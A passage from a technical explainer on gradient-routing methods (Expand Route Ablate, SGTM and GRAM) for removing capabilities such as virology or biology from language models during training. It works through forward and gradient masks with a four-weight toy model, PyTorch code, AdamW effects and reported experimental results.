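Cloud and colleagues remove a capability from a language model with a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. The details below come from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the forget data are the stories that mention trees or forests.

The first step, Expand, creates the module before training by adding 64 randomly initialised neurons to the feed-forward part of each of the first five of the model's eight layers. The researchers chose feed-forward neurons because earlier work had found evidence that factual knowledge is stored there. When they tried attention heads instead, ablation did more damage to performance on the retained tasks.

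In the Route step, the model trains from scratch on all the stories. Gradients from retain stories update all the parameters, including the new neurons. On selected tokens in forget stories, the new neurons get the full gradient, while the original neurons in the same five layers get a reduced or negative one. The mask does not cover the attention heads or the other three layers, so forget stories train those too.

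The more typical a token is of forget stories, the more the mask reduces its gradient. The word "the" is common in all stories and keeps a weight of 1 for the original neurons. "Bird" is about four times as frequent in forget stories as in the others, and its weight is 0.27. "Tree" occurs only in forget stories, and its weight is −0.75. Because this weight is negative, the original neurons get steadily worse at predicting "tree" while the new ones learn to predict it.

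The Ablate step deletes the new neurons. A short round of fine-tuning on 64 retain stories then repairs some of the damage, usually reaching its best result within two steps. Deletion had almost no effect on a control model that went through the same expansion, deletion and fine-tuning without routing. The rise in forget loss therefore comes from the routing and not from deleting 320 neurons.

The negative weights raise doubt about what the deletion removes. If the original neurons have learned to suppress the word "tree", the ablated model may retain information about trees and only avoid the word. Cloud and colleagues compared its losses with those of a model trained without the forget stories. The ablated model had a higher loss on forget tokens that the mask had not targeted and a lower loss on the targeted ones, which is the opposite of what avoidance alone would produce. They describe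 these measurements as preliminary, and the text samples seem less reassuring. In a story about a kind girl, whose opening had nothing to do with trees, an ablated model wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". A model that had never been trained on text about trees would presumably have named a different object there.

The procedure also requires choosing which tokens to route, how many neurons to add, in which layers, and with what weights. Cloud and colleagues report that results are sensitive to all of these choices, which makes it hard to balance removal against performance on retained tasks.

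### Activation gradients or parameter gradients

The stop-gradient code masks activations, the values that neurons output. Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of the parameters instead. The two sound nearly equivalent, since both aim to stop virology texts from changing the core, but they train the network differently. A feed-forward part with its biases left out shows why:

$$z = \phi(W_1 x), \qquad y = W_2 z$$

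The weights $W_1$ feed the hidden neurons, $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the weights $W_2$, called the down-projection, turn the neurons' values $z$ into the output $y$. Backpropagation computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\, z^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = W_2^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

and then uses $\partial L/\partial z$ to find the gradients of $W_1$ and of all earlier layers.

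On a virology text, an activation mask sets the core neurons' entries in $\partial L/\partial z$ to zero. Their weights in $W_1$ then get no update, as intended. But the gradient of $W_2$ does not contain $\partial L/\partial z$, so the core neurons' down-projection weights in $W_2$ keep learning from virology. These weights belong to the core and survive ablation, so virology knowledge can leak through them. The attention heads' output projection has the same problem.

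The activation mask also changes the gradients of earlier layers, because it removes the part that flows back through the core neurons. Suppose a module parameter in an earlier layer has a true gradient of 0.3, made up of 0.5 through the next layer's core neurons and −0.2 through its module neurons. With the mask, the parameter receives only the −0.2 and moves in the wrong direction. In a real transformer, skip connections reduce this distortion but don't eliminate it, because they carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged and let gradients back the same way.

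A parameter mask avoids both effects. The training program computes all gradients in full, then sets those of the core to zero before the optimizer updates the weights. The module's parameters get their true gradients in every layer, and the core's down-projection weights stay fixed. In the general definition, the zeros are on the edges that lead out of the parameters, so no gradient further back depends on them. The zeroing has to happen before the program adds the gradients from virology texts to those from other texts, because it can't separate them afterwards.

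This approach requires an explicit rule for which parameters belong to the module. Shilov and colleagues give the module the weights that lead into its hidden neurons, those neurons' biases, and the down-projection weights that carry their output. For an attention head, the module gets the head's own weights and the matching part of the output projection. All neurons share the output biases, so these belong to the core. The word embeddings, which are the vectors that represent input tokens, also belong to the core unless the forget data need many tokens of their own. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, data in both languages updated the embeddings.

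To compare the variants, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The activation-gradient version was very inefficient. By the end of training, its losses on biology and on other subjects were about the same as those of a model trained on filtered data after a fifth of its run. Their own method, SGTM, did much better, but it also applies a forward mask to some of the retain data, so the two methods differ in more than the type of gradient mask.

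Another variant isolates the down-projection effect better. It differs from SGTM only in letting forget data also update the down-projections and the attention output projections. Its final loss on retained subjects was lower than that of full SGTM, but at any given retain loss it kept more biology knowledge than both SGTM and models trained on filtered data. Blocking updates to these weights therefore improved removal but somewhat worsened general performance.

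### Clusters in place of labels

All these methods need someone to decide in advance which data teach the unwanted capability. *Learn to be Unlearned*, a 2026 workshop paper, instead clusters the training data by meaning, without labels. It splits the model's parameters into blocks and trains a small router to choose which block gets the main gradient update for each cluster. The forward pass still uses every block.

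To make the model forget a particular example, a developer keeps the router frozen and uses an existing unlearning method to change only the block that holds information about that example, since blocks are not meant to be deleted. This can still damage other knowledge in that block, but the other blocks stay the same. The paper reports tests on two standard unlearning benchmarks, TOFU, which uses facts about fictitious authors, and MUSE, which uses news articles and books. The models kept more of their general usefulness than with existing unlearning methods, while forgetting and the remaining privacy risk were about the same.

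Automatic clusters are convenient, but they make removing a whole capability riskier because a topic such as virology may not get its own cluster. If it shares one with general medicine, the same block will learn both. A block can also pick up some content from clusters other than its main one if it gets smaller updates from them.

### The module stays on for every text

Cloud and colleagues see the full forward pass as an advantage over DEMix, whose separate experts each train on less data and can't use what the others have learned. With gradient routing, virology texts and recipes can update different parameters, while the model still uses all of them to process every text.

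This also means that the module contributes to the model's output on recipes. In Expand, Route, Ablate, recipes would also train the module, because gradients from retain data reach the whole network. A stricter mask could block those updates, but the module's output on recipes would still enter every layer's sum. The core could then come to rely on that output, as the general neurons did in Ghosal and colleagues' test of gradient masking. The brief fine-tuning after ablation is meant to repair the damage from removing the module.

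Suppose the module supplies 3 of the 10 that the layer should output on recipes, and never learns from recipes. Training raises the core's part from 6 to 7, which brings the error to zero, so the core stops changing. If someone then deletes the module, the layer outputs 7 on every recipe.

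## What does each mask do in a model small enough to solve by hand?

In the last example, the module's contribution stayed at 3 while the core adjusted to it. In real training both parts learn at once, and how much each ends up contributing depends on which texts update which part. We can follow this to the end of training in a model with four weights. This illustrative model comes from none of the papers, and its numbers are only for comparing the masks.

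### Four weights

Every text carries a signal $s = 1$, which stands for ordinary language. Virology texts, the forget data, also carry a signal $f = 1$. Recipes, the retain data, have $f = 0$. The core and the module each have one weight for each signal, and the model adds their outputs:

$$y = \underbrace{u_s s + u_f f}_{\text{core}} + \underbrace{v_s s + v_f f}_{\text{module}}$$

The correct output is 1 on a recipe and 3 on a virology text, which is the 1 shared by all texts plus 2 specific to virology. A core trained on recipes alone learns $u_s = 1$, leaves $u_f$ at zero, and outputs 1 on both kinds of text. This is the filtered model, and the core should match it after the module is deleted. An output above 1 on virology means leakage, and any output other than 1 on recipes means deletion has damaged a retained task.

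The error is the correct output minus the actual one, $e_r$ on recipes and $e_f$ on virology. The loss is $\tfrac12 e_r^2 + \tfrac12 e_f^2$, so both kinds of text count equally. All weights start at zero and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps. With steps that small, it makes no difference whether an update uses one text or the whole data set, as *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) points out for linear networks. Without a mask, the weights change at these rates:

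$$\frac{du_s}{dt} = \frac{dv_s}{dt} = e_r + e_f, \qquad \frac{du_f}{dt} = \frac{dv_f}{dt} = e_f$$

Each weight therefore ends up equal to the sum of all the errors that trained it. Let $R = \int e_r\,dt$ and $F = \int e_f\,dt$ be the errors on recipes and on virology, added up over the whole run. An $s$ weight that learns from both kinds of text ends at $R + F$, and an $f$ weight can only accumulate $F$, because recipes contain no $f$. Solving the model only requires finding the $R$ and $F$ that make the final errors zero.

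This method still works with forward masks. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analyses linear networks with gates that switch pathways on and off for each example, and finds that the gates enter the gradient-flow equations only through the statistics of the data that each pathway receives. With a gradient mask, which is not a gate of this kind, the equations in this small model stay linear and are just as easy to solve.

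### Why random dropping removes nothing

With no mask at all, $u_s$ and $v_s$ both end at $R + F$, and $u_f$ and $v_f$ both end at $F$. The trained model must output 1 on recipes and 2 more on virology:

$$2(R + F) = 1, \qquad 2F = 2$$

So $F = 1$ and $R = -0.5$, which gives the core $u_s = 0.5$ and $u_f = 1$. After the module is deleted, the core outputs 0.5 on recipes and 1.5 on virology. The module held half of what the model had learned, including half of what recipes need. $R$ is negative because the large virology errors also raise the $s$ weights, so the output on recipes overshoots 1 early on, and updates on recipes then lower it for much of the run.

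Now suppose training switches the module off half the time, regardless of the text. The core must then output the right answers, 1 and 3, both by itself and together with the module. Only $u_s = 1$, $u_f = 2$ and a module with both weights at zero meet these four conditions. The core still outputs 3 on virology after the module is deleted, so deletion doesn't remove the capability.

The accumulated errors show how the core comes to replace the module. Split $F$ into $F_{\text{on}}$ and $F_{\text{off}}$, the errors on virology with the module on and off. Each case makes up half the training:

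$$u_f = \tfrac12 (F_{\text{on}} + F_{\text{off}}) = 2, \qquad v_f = \tfrac12 F_{\text{on}} = 0$$

Hence $F_{\text{on}} = 0$ and $F_{\text{off}} = 4$. The module learns virology at first, but whenever it is off, the core learns to close the whole remaining gap alone. When the module is on again, the two together overshoot, the error turns negative, and the module unlearns what it had learned. All the net learning of $u_f$ happens on texts where the module was off.

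Dropping the module on recipes doesn't cause this. If the module were off for every recipe and for half the virology texts, the core would still end up with all the virology. A lower dropout rate only slows the move to the core, so some virology may remain in the module when training ends. The random version of SpecDrop left each category's own branch off a tenth of the time, which similarly pushes the other branches to learn what that branch learns.

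### Dropping the module on retain data only

A forward mask that drops the module on recipes and keeps it on for virology avoids this duplication. The core alone now has to output 1 on recipes, so $u_s = 1$ at the end of training. Virology texts update all four weights. Each of $u_f$, $v_s$ and $v_f$ collects $F$ and nothing else, because recipes never reach the module:

$$u_s = R + F = 1, \qquad 1 + 3F = 3$$

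This gives $F = 2/3$ and $R = 1/3$. After deletion, the core outputs 1 on recipes, so the retained task is intact, but it outputs 1.67 on virology. A third of the virology has leaked because the learning was split across three weights, one of which was in the core.

Scaling down the core's updates on virology reduces the leak. If only a share $p$ of each update goes through, $u_f$ becomes $pF$ and the second equation becomes $1 + (2 + p)F = 3$. The core's excess on virology is then $2p/(2 + p)$. It falls from 0.67 at $p = 1$ to 0.4 at $p = 0.5$, and reaches zero only when the mask blocks these updates completely.

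### Masking the gradient only

Next, leave the module on for every text and block virology updates to the core. Recipes still update everything, as in Expand, Route, Ablate. Nothing can now change $u_f$, because recipes don't carry $f$ and the mask blocks the texts that do. The other weights end at

$$u_s = R, \qquad v_s = R + F, \qquad v_f = F$$

The extra 2 on virology must come from $v_f$, so $F = 2$. The output on recipes must be 1, so $2R + F = 1$, which gives $R = -0.5$. After deletion, the core therefore outputs −0.5 on both kinds of text.

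The core ends up below zero on recipes even though it trained on them throughout. At the start the errors are 1 and 3, so the module's weight for ordinary language, $v_s$, grows at a rate of 4 and the core's, $u_s$, at a rate of 1. The module's weight rises quickly because virology texts also use ordinary language, and it adds to the output on recipes as well. That output soon passes 1, which makes the recipe error negative, and the core then learns to cancel the module's surplus. Removing the module leaves only the cancellation. The core has become dependent on the module, although no virology has leaked into it.

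Blocking more updates doesn't help here. Under the stricter rule that Ghosal and colleagues tested, recipes no longer update $v_s$, which ends at $F = 2$. Training on recipes must still bring the total back to 1, so $u_s = -1$, and the core outputs −1 on both kinds of text.

Damage like this also distorts the measure of removal. A core that outputs −0.5 on virology has a loss of 6.1 there, while the filtered model's loss is 2.0, so the capability looks more thoroughly removed than if the model had never been trained on virology. Fine-tuning on recipes after deletion corrects this by raising $u_s$ to 1 and leaving $u_f$ at zero, which turns the damaged core into the filtered model. The same fine-tuning can't repair leakage. In the model trained without a mask, it would also raise $u_s$ to 1, but $u_f$ would stay at 1 and the core would output 2 on virology. Real networks, such as those of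 Cloud and colleagues, recover less completely from damage.

### Using both masks

With both masks, recipes run through the core alone, while virology texts run through both the core and the module but update only the module. Training on recipes sets $u_s = R = 1$, and $u_f$ stays at zero. On virology texts the core already outputs 1, so the module learns the remaining 2, split evenly between its two weights, and $F = 1$. After the module is deleted, the core outputs 1 on both kinds of text, exactly as it does after filtering.

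All-or-nothing routing drops the core on virology texts as well, and the core again learns only $u_s = 1$. But the module has to produce the full 3 by itself instead of 2, so it learns ordinary language too. Both of its weights end at 1.5. The two parts never run together in training, so if someone switches both on for a virology text, the output is 4 instead of 3.

The table adds the outputs with the module still in place. "Sometimes on" means the module runs and learns on some of the recipes.

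| Training rule | Core alone, recipes | Core alone, virology | With module, recipes | With module, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| No mask | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Module dropped at random on all texts | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Module dropped on recipes only | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Gradient mask, recipes update everything | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient mask, recipes update the core only | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
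| Both masks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both masks, module sometimes on for recipes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Learning the basics twice can waste a lot of compute. On children's stories, DEMix reached a compute ratio of only 0.18 on the topics whose modules were kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to each expert having to learn basic language from its own small share of the data. That can't be the whole reason, because the expert for general stories had 44 of the 48 topics to learn from, and DEMix still scored only 0.25 on those stories.

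### How much depends on the rule for retain data

Under every gradient mask in the table, $u_f$ stays at zero, so the core has no weight for virology. How the core handles recipes depends only on the rule for retain data. If the module is always on, the core learns to cancel part of the module's output. If the module is always off, the core is correct on its own, but the complete model wrongly outputs 2 on recipes because it adds the module's $v_s = 1$, which was never trained on them.

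Running the module on some recipes solves both problems. The core must then output 1 both alone and with the module added, which forces $v_s$ to zero and leaves all the virology in $v_f = 2$. Any share of recipes strictly between none and all eventually gives this result, though a very small share takes a long time. Real networks show a milder form of the problem. In one run by Roland and colleagues, no module ever ran on general stories, and some of the specialised batches also updated the core. The compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 after ablation and 0.87 with a module active.

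Which rule does less harm depends on the correct output on virology. When it is 3, letting recipes update the module is safer, because the core outputs −0.5 instead of −1. If it were 1.5, the core would output 0.25 when recipes update everything and 0.5 when they update only the core, so updating only the core would do less harm. At 2, the two rules do equal harm. Under both rules, training does not push the core to work alone if it never runs alone during training.

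### What four weights leave out

The outputs of this model's parts are added together, so deleting the module only subtracts its output. In a real network, the later layers are nonlinear and respond to the sum in less predictable ways. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) notes that deep linear networks can represent only linear mappings, but that their learning dynamics resemble those of nonlinear networks. This gives some support to using linear models to study training, but not to relying on their exact numbers, and the model here has only one layer. The results also depend on starting at zero. With random starting values, the gradient mask would leave $u_f$ at its initial value, and the unmasked model would not divide the work evenly.

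Some results depend on how fast each part learns. Suppose the module learns ten times as fast as the core. With the module dropped on recipes only, the core's excess on virology shrinks from 0.67 to about 0.10, because the module removes most of the error before the core can learn from it. With the gradient mask only, the core ends at −0.09 instead of −0.5, which is still far from 1. With both masks, the results don't change, because the mask keeps $u_f$ fixed and the recipes determine $u_s$.

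Real optimizers change the learning speeds in a more complicated way. AdamW, which both Roland and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues use, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and scales its steps by them, so the final weights are no longer plain sums of errors. These averages, called the optimizer's state, can move a weight even when its current gradient is zero. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a module for a rare subject could shrink through thousands of steps on other texts. Roland and colleagues give the core and each module a separate optimizer and run each optimizer only when its part has received gradients, which should prevent this.

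The four-weight module always has room for what it must learn. The masks would behave differently if its output on virology could not exceed 1. If the mask only drops the module on recipes, the core learns the missing 1, and leakage rises. If the mask also blocks the core's updates, nothing learns it, and the complete model outputs 2 instead of 3. Shilov and colleagues saw a similar effect: before ablation, their standard model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Versions with larger modules and looser masks did better, so the module's small size may be only part of the reason.

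The most favorable simplification is that recipes contain no trace of $f$. Suppose instead that some retain texts, say on general biology, carry a faint signal of $f = 0.1$ and have a correct output of 1.2. The core can fit these texts only by learning $u_f = 2$. With enough training, both the core and the filtered model then output 3 on virology without having learned from any virology text.

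## How are the two masks combined in one training run?

In the four-weight model, the core matched the filtered model when virology texts updated only the module and at least some recipes ran without the module. Two methods apply this combination to real language models. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM; Shilov and colleagues, December 2025) reserves part of an ordinary network as the module. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM; Roland and colleagues, July 2026) adds several small modules to a network, one for each subject. In an earlier abstract, Roland and colleagues called the method gradient-routed mixture-of-experts (GR-MoE). Unlike most mixture-of-experts models, GRAM has no learned router. Instead, each text's label determines which parts run and which parts learn.

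### SGTM

Before training, the developer assigns a few attention heads and hidden neurons in every layer to the module and sorts the training data into three groups. Each group has its own rule:

| Training data | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Whole network runs | Module only |
| Confidently labelled retain data | Module set to zero | Core only |
| All other data | Whole network runs | Module and core |

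A parameter mask blocks all updates to the core on labelled forget data, and a forward mask temporarily sets the module's weights to zero on confidently labelled retain data. The module's neurons then output zero, so their down-projection weights get no gradient. The weights leading into those neurons get none either, because their gradient flows back through the down-projection weights, which are now zero. The forward mask therefore also keeps these retain texts from updating the module. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the module's weights to zero.

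The middle group is for texts that a classifier confidently recognises as harmless, and doubtful texts go into the last group. In the experiments, however, Shilov and colleagues drew the middle group at random. It contained 25% of the English stories when they removed Spanish, and 10% of the non-biology articles when they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, so the two masks together covered about 13% of that training data, and the model trained normally on the rest.

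In the four-weight model, even such a small share would eventually be enough. But a random draw is more favourable than a classifier's selection. A classifier would probably be most confident about articles on football or film, so the core might get little practice on medical articles without the module, even though that is where it is most likely to depend on the module.

### GRAM

GRAM leaves the attention heads whole and adds modules only to the feed-forward part of each layer. The original feed-forward part always runs, and the layer adds the outputs of whichever modules are on:

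$$h = f_{\text{core}}(x) + \sum_{i} m_i\, f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model has 6,400 hidden neurons per layer in the original feed-forward part and 640 in each of the four modules. The modules are for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialised code. Each module has 49.2 million parameters across all layers. The extra neurons add computation to each training step, so the researchers shortened the run to keep the total equal to the baseline's.

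Two probabilities control the masks. The auxiliary spread $p_{as}$ is the probability that a batch on a module's own subject also updates the core. The core robustness $p_{cr}$ is the probability that a batch of general text runs with one randomly chosen module switched on. The rule for a batch fits in a few lines:

```python
def route(subject, modules, p_as, p_cr):
    if subject == "general":
        on = {random.choice(modules)} if random.random() < p_cr else set()
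        return on, on | {"core"}
    learns = {subject}
    if random.random() < p_as:
        learns.add("core")
    return {subject}, learns
```

The function returns the set of modules that run alongside the core and the set of parts that the batch updates. A virology batch always runs through the core and the virology module, and always updates the module. A general batch always updates the core, and also updates the module if one is on. After training, the developer keeps the core and any chosen modules and deletes the other modules.

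Roland and colleagues set $p_{as}$ to 0.3 and $p_{cr}$ to 0.5 on children's stories. They used 0.5 and 0.2 for the 800-million-parameter model. A third setting, the auxiliary factor $p_{af}$, controls how often training draws on each specialised subject. In the larger model it was 4 for Lisp and 3 for the other subjects, so virology batches appeared at three times their share of the data, and general batches slightly below theirs.

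With these settings, each module trains on far more general text than text on its own subject. A fifth of the 16 billion tokens of general text run with one of the four modules on, so each module trains on about 800 million general tokens. The virology module trains on about 120 million tokens of virology (40 million tokens used three times each). It can still specialise in virology, presumably because the core predicts general text well without it, leaving the module little to learn from that text. Similarly, in the four-weight model, the module's weight for ordinary language ends at zero.

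The module should learn from the general text it runs on. Suppose that, in the four-weight model, the module runs on a fifth of the recipes but never learns from them, and virology texts update only the module. On recipes, the core then outputs 0.78 by itself and 1.89 with the module on, though the right answer is 1 in both cases. This happens because only the core adjusts to the recipes, and no single setting of the core can be right both with and without the module.

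The module can be made of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to existing weight matrices, instead of added neurons. Roland and colleagues tested both versions at 100 million parameters with GRAM's training rule, and the two performed about equally well. The results changed more when they trained the core first and then added either type of module by fine-tuning, instead of training the core and module together.

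### Strict in opposite places

In both methods, the gradient mask limits leakage and the forward mask limits dependence on the module. Both methods keep the core on for virology texts, so the module can build on the core's knowledge of grammar and general science.

SGTM and GRAM differ mainly in how strictly they apply each mask:

| | SGTM | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Module | Reserved heads and neurons, one module in the experiments | Added neurons, one module per subject |
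| Labelled forget data | Never update the core | Update the core with probability $p_{as}$ |
| Retain or general data that run without a given module | 10% of non-biology text (Wikipedia) | About 95% of general text (800 million parameters) |
| Attention | Some heads belong to the module | All heads belong to the core |
| Embeddings | Core, or updated by all data | Core |
| Normalisation layers | Updated by all data | Core |

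SGTM stops any labelled forget data from updating the core, but runs the module on most retain data. GRAM keeps each module off for nearly all general text, but lets up to half of the virology batches update the core. Those batches update the whole core, including the attention heads and the embeddings, while the remaining virology batches update only the module.

The four-weight model shows how much virology GRAM's looser gradient mask could let into the core. If the module runs and learns on some recipes, and virology updates reach the core with probability $p$, the core's excess output on virology is $2p/(1+p)$. At $p = 0.5$ that is 0.67, a third of the virology. A large network should leak less, because only a small fraction of the core's updates come from virology and the module has its own optimizer.

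Some leakage is acceptable because the core also learns useful things from specialised text. In tests by Roland and colleagues, raising $p_{as}$ improved performance on general text and on the kept subjects, but left more of the removed capability in the core. They think limiting the core's updates from such text may be an important difference from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan. That method isolates many individual facts with sparse masks and does not restrict what the shared parameters learn from the forget data.

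### A separate optimizer for each part

Roland and colleagues credit the idea of a separate AdamW optimizer for each part to Shilov and colleagues. Neither paper explains why this is necessary, but AdamW's stored averages and weight decay suggest a reason, since both can change a weight whose current gradient is zero. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a paper on unusually large activations in transformers, splits an AdamW step into three parts:

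$$\Delta\theta = \Delta\theta_{\text{state}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{gradient}} - \eta\lambda\theta$$

The first part of an AdamW update is the step the optimizer would take from its stored averages if the new gradient were zero. The second is the change the new gradient makes to that step. The third is weight decay, whose strength depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and a constant $\lambda$. Setting a gradient to zero removes only the second part.

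AdamW's stored averages would make a module drift even while its gradient is zero. AdamW divides its running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and both papers use decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95 for these averages. If the gradient becomes zero after a virology step, each later step is about 0.92 times the size of the one before. Together, these later steps move the module about twelve times as far as the virology step did, in a direction that the most recent virology texts largely determined.

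Weight decay would do more lasting damage. The 800-million-parameter run has about 23,000 steps, a peak learning rate of 0.00057 and a weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1. If weight decay acted at every step, a module weight that never received a gradient would shrink to less than a third of its initial value. A separate optimizer that runs only when the module has gradients to apply keeps the module from drifting or shrinking between updates.

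A shared optimizer would harm the core less than the modules. If the program sets the core's gradients to zero on a virology batch, the optimizer still changes the core, but that step comes from earlier permitted updates, so it adds no new virology. The separate optimizers mainly protect the modules, which go much longer without gradients.

*Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning a model on one task after another, masks the finished AdamW step instead of the gradient, so that weight decay doesn't change protected parameters either. For gradient routing, the program would need to mask the gradient as well. Otherwise, the core wouldn't move on the virology batch, but its running average of gradients would still include the virology gradient. With a decay rate of 0.9, only a tenth of that gradient's contribution takes effect immediately, so the mask would block that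 tenth and let the other nine tenths reach the core during later steps on recipes.

### Mixed batches

The rules so far assume one batch per update. Large models usually train with gradient accumulation, in which the program runs several small batches, adds up their gradients and updates the parameters once. This has the effect of a large batch but uses less memory. Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model used 672 text sequences per update. Each of eight processors handled 12 sequences at a time and accumulated gradients over seven rounds.

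If the small batches have different routes, the sum mixes gradients that should stay separate. Suppose a virology batch gives a core weight a gradient of 0.4, which the mask should discard, and a recipe batch gives it −0.1, which should count. PyTorch adds both to the same stored total, giving 0.3. The weight then moves in the wrong direction, and the program can't recover the −0.1 from the total.

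The simplest solution is uniform accumulation, where all the small batches in an update have the same route. The program can then add up all the gradients and run only the optimizers of the parts that should learn. But each update then contains only one type of data, so virology appears in occasional updates of its own between long runs of general text. Ideally, every update would have roughly the same mixture as the whole data set.

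Heterogeneous accumulation allows different routes within one update. For each small batch, the program runs the parts that shouldn't learn on frozen copies of their parameters. In PyTorch, this can look as follows:

```python
def run(part, x, learn):
    if learn:
        return part(x)
    frozen = {name: p.detach() for name, p in part.named_parameters()}
    return torch.func.functional_call(part, frozen, (x,))
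```

The frozen copies share memory with the real parameters, so the output doesn't change and the copies need almost no extra space. The real parameters receive no gradient from the batch, so their accumulated gradient comes only from the batches meant to update them. The function detaches the parameters but not the input `x`, so the gradient still flows back to earlier layers in full. Freezing the parameters therefore has the same effect as SGTM's parameter mask and avoids the distortion caused by detaching a layer's output.

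Roland and colleagues think it does little harm if the core accidentally picks up some virology gradients, since $p_{as}$ already lets many of them through. They worry more that general text will dilute the modules' limited training on their own subjects. But under their training rule, a module that runs on general text is supposed to learn from it, and a module that is off gets no gradient. The paper doesn't make clear which general gradients would reach a module by mistake.

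They compared the two types of accumulation at 200 million parameters, in one run per setting and with $p_{af}$ at 1. The comparison included FT-LoRA, which trains a core on general text only and then fine-tunes an adapter for each subject. The compute ratios are relative to the baseline with heterogeneous accumulation. Each cell shows the change from uniform to heterogeneous accumulation:

| Compute ratio on | Baseline | GRAM | FT-LoRA |
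|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| Kept subjects | 0.76 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 1.11 | 0.83 → 0.90 |
| Removed subjects | – | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

For GRAM, heterogeneous accumulation raised the compute ratio from 0.94 to 0.99 on general text and from 0.75 to 1.11 on the kept subjects. On the removed subjects, the ratio barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. Heterogeneous accumulation therefore helped the modules learn their subjects without leaving more of those subjects in the core.

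Most of GRAM's gain of 0.36 could come from mixing subjects within each update, which would help any model. The baseline has no modules or masks, yet its ratio on the specialised subjects rose from 0.76 to 1.00. That leaves about 0.12 that could be specific to GRAM, and a single run can't show whether a difference of that size is more than chance. Roland and colleagues conclude instead that the effect is specific to GRAM, and they suspect that it comes from switching modules on for general text.

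The choice of accumulation also explains the high auxiliary factors. In most of their larger experiments, including the 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues used uniform accumulation for GRAM and drew the specialised subjects three or four times as often to make up for the weaker learning. They now believe a factor of 1 would be enough with heterogeneous accumulation. They also expect GRAM's reported results on kept subjects at 400 and 800 million parameters are slightly too low, because uniform accumulation hurt GRAM more than the methods it was compared with.

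## Which mask leaves less of the removed capability behind?

SGTM and GRAM each combine a forward mask with a gradient mask, so their overall results don't show which mask keeps a capability out of the core. Two experiments come closer to separating the two masks' effects. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with the original gradient routing and with a method that has only a forward mask. Roland and colleagues changed the strength of GRAM's gradient mask while keeping its forward mask the same.

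The forward masks in these experiments switch off different parts of the network. Shilov and colleagues' forward-only method drops the core on forget data, while GRAM drops each module on most retain data. In the four-weight model, dropping the core on virology texts leaves no virology in the core, but dropping the module on recipes lets a third of the virology leak into the core.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

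Shilov and colleagues' comparison used the 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget subject. An automatic classifier scored every article on 64 topics, and the highest-scoring topic became the article's only label. Two reference models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which often contain some biology. Both models trained for as many steps as the other models.

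An undertrained model has a high loss on every subject, including biology. Shilov and colleagues therefore recorded losses at regular intervals during training and plotted biology loss against loss on other subjects. Of two models with the same loss on other subjects, the one with the higher biology loss has the better trade-off.

The paper calls the forward-only method Activation Masking and describes it as a "deterministic data-dependent dropout layer". On a biology article, it switches off the core's neurons and attention heads, so the text runs through only one head and 64 hidden neurons in each layer. The paper doesn't describe a matching rule that switches the module off on other articles. Activation Masking therefore tests whether switching off the core on biology articles keeps biology out of the core, but it doesn't test the kind of dropout that GRAM uses.

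Activation Masking had a trade-off curve similar to the weak filter's. This makes sense, because its core is off for every article labelled as biology and so learns from the same articles as the weakly filtered model. The original gradient routing also followed this curve, so at equal loss on other subjects it removed about as much biology as Activation Masking. Both methods needed more compute than the weak filter to reach the same losses, and gradient routing slowed learning more than Activation Masking did.

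Shilov and colleagues say that Activation Masking, like the original gradient routing, lets biology articles update the down-projection weights. The chain rule suggests a smaller leak. The gradient of a down-projection weight has its neuron's output as a factor, so the weight gets no update if the mask sets that output to zero. Biology articles could then affect the surviving parameters only through shared parts such as the output biases. A smaller leak would fit the result better, since a large one should have put Activation Masking below the weak filter's curve.

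SGTM had the best trade-off. At any given loss on general subjects, its biology loss was higher than that of either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues found the same when they compared the models at equal loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM's final loss on these related subjects fell between those of the two filtered models, while its biology loss was higher than both. It had therefore learned some medicine and chemistry that the strict filter excluded, but less biology than the weakly filtered model.

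Imperfect labels may explain why SGTM can do better than a filter. Each article has only one label, so an article on a disease may count as medicine and still explain how cells work. The weakly filtered model learns that biology in its ordinary parameters. SGTM's module is on for most such articles and can absorb some of their biology. In the bilingual experiment, only about 0.7% of the unlabelled forget data leaked into the core. Repeating the biology experiment with "Military and Warfare" as the forget subject gave the same ordering, with SGTM ahead of both filters at any given retain loss.

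SGTM's advantage over filtering looks large in terms of compute, but its size depends on an extrapolation. The filtered models were as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 4% to 5% of the compute, and SGTM was as good as one trained with 1%. Shilov and colleagues based this conversion on four ordinary models, the smallest of which used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute, so the 1% figure falls below the range they trained.

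### What the variants of SGTM add

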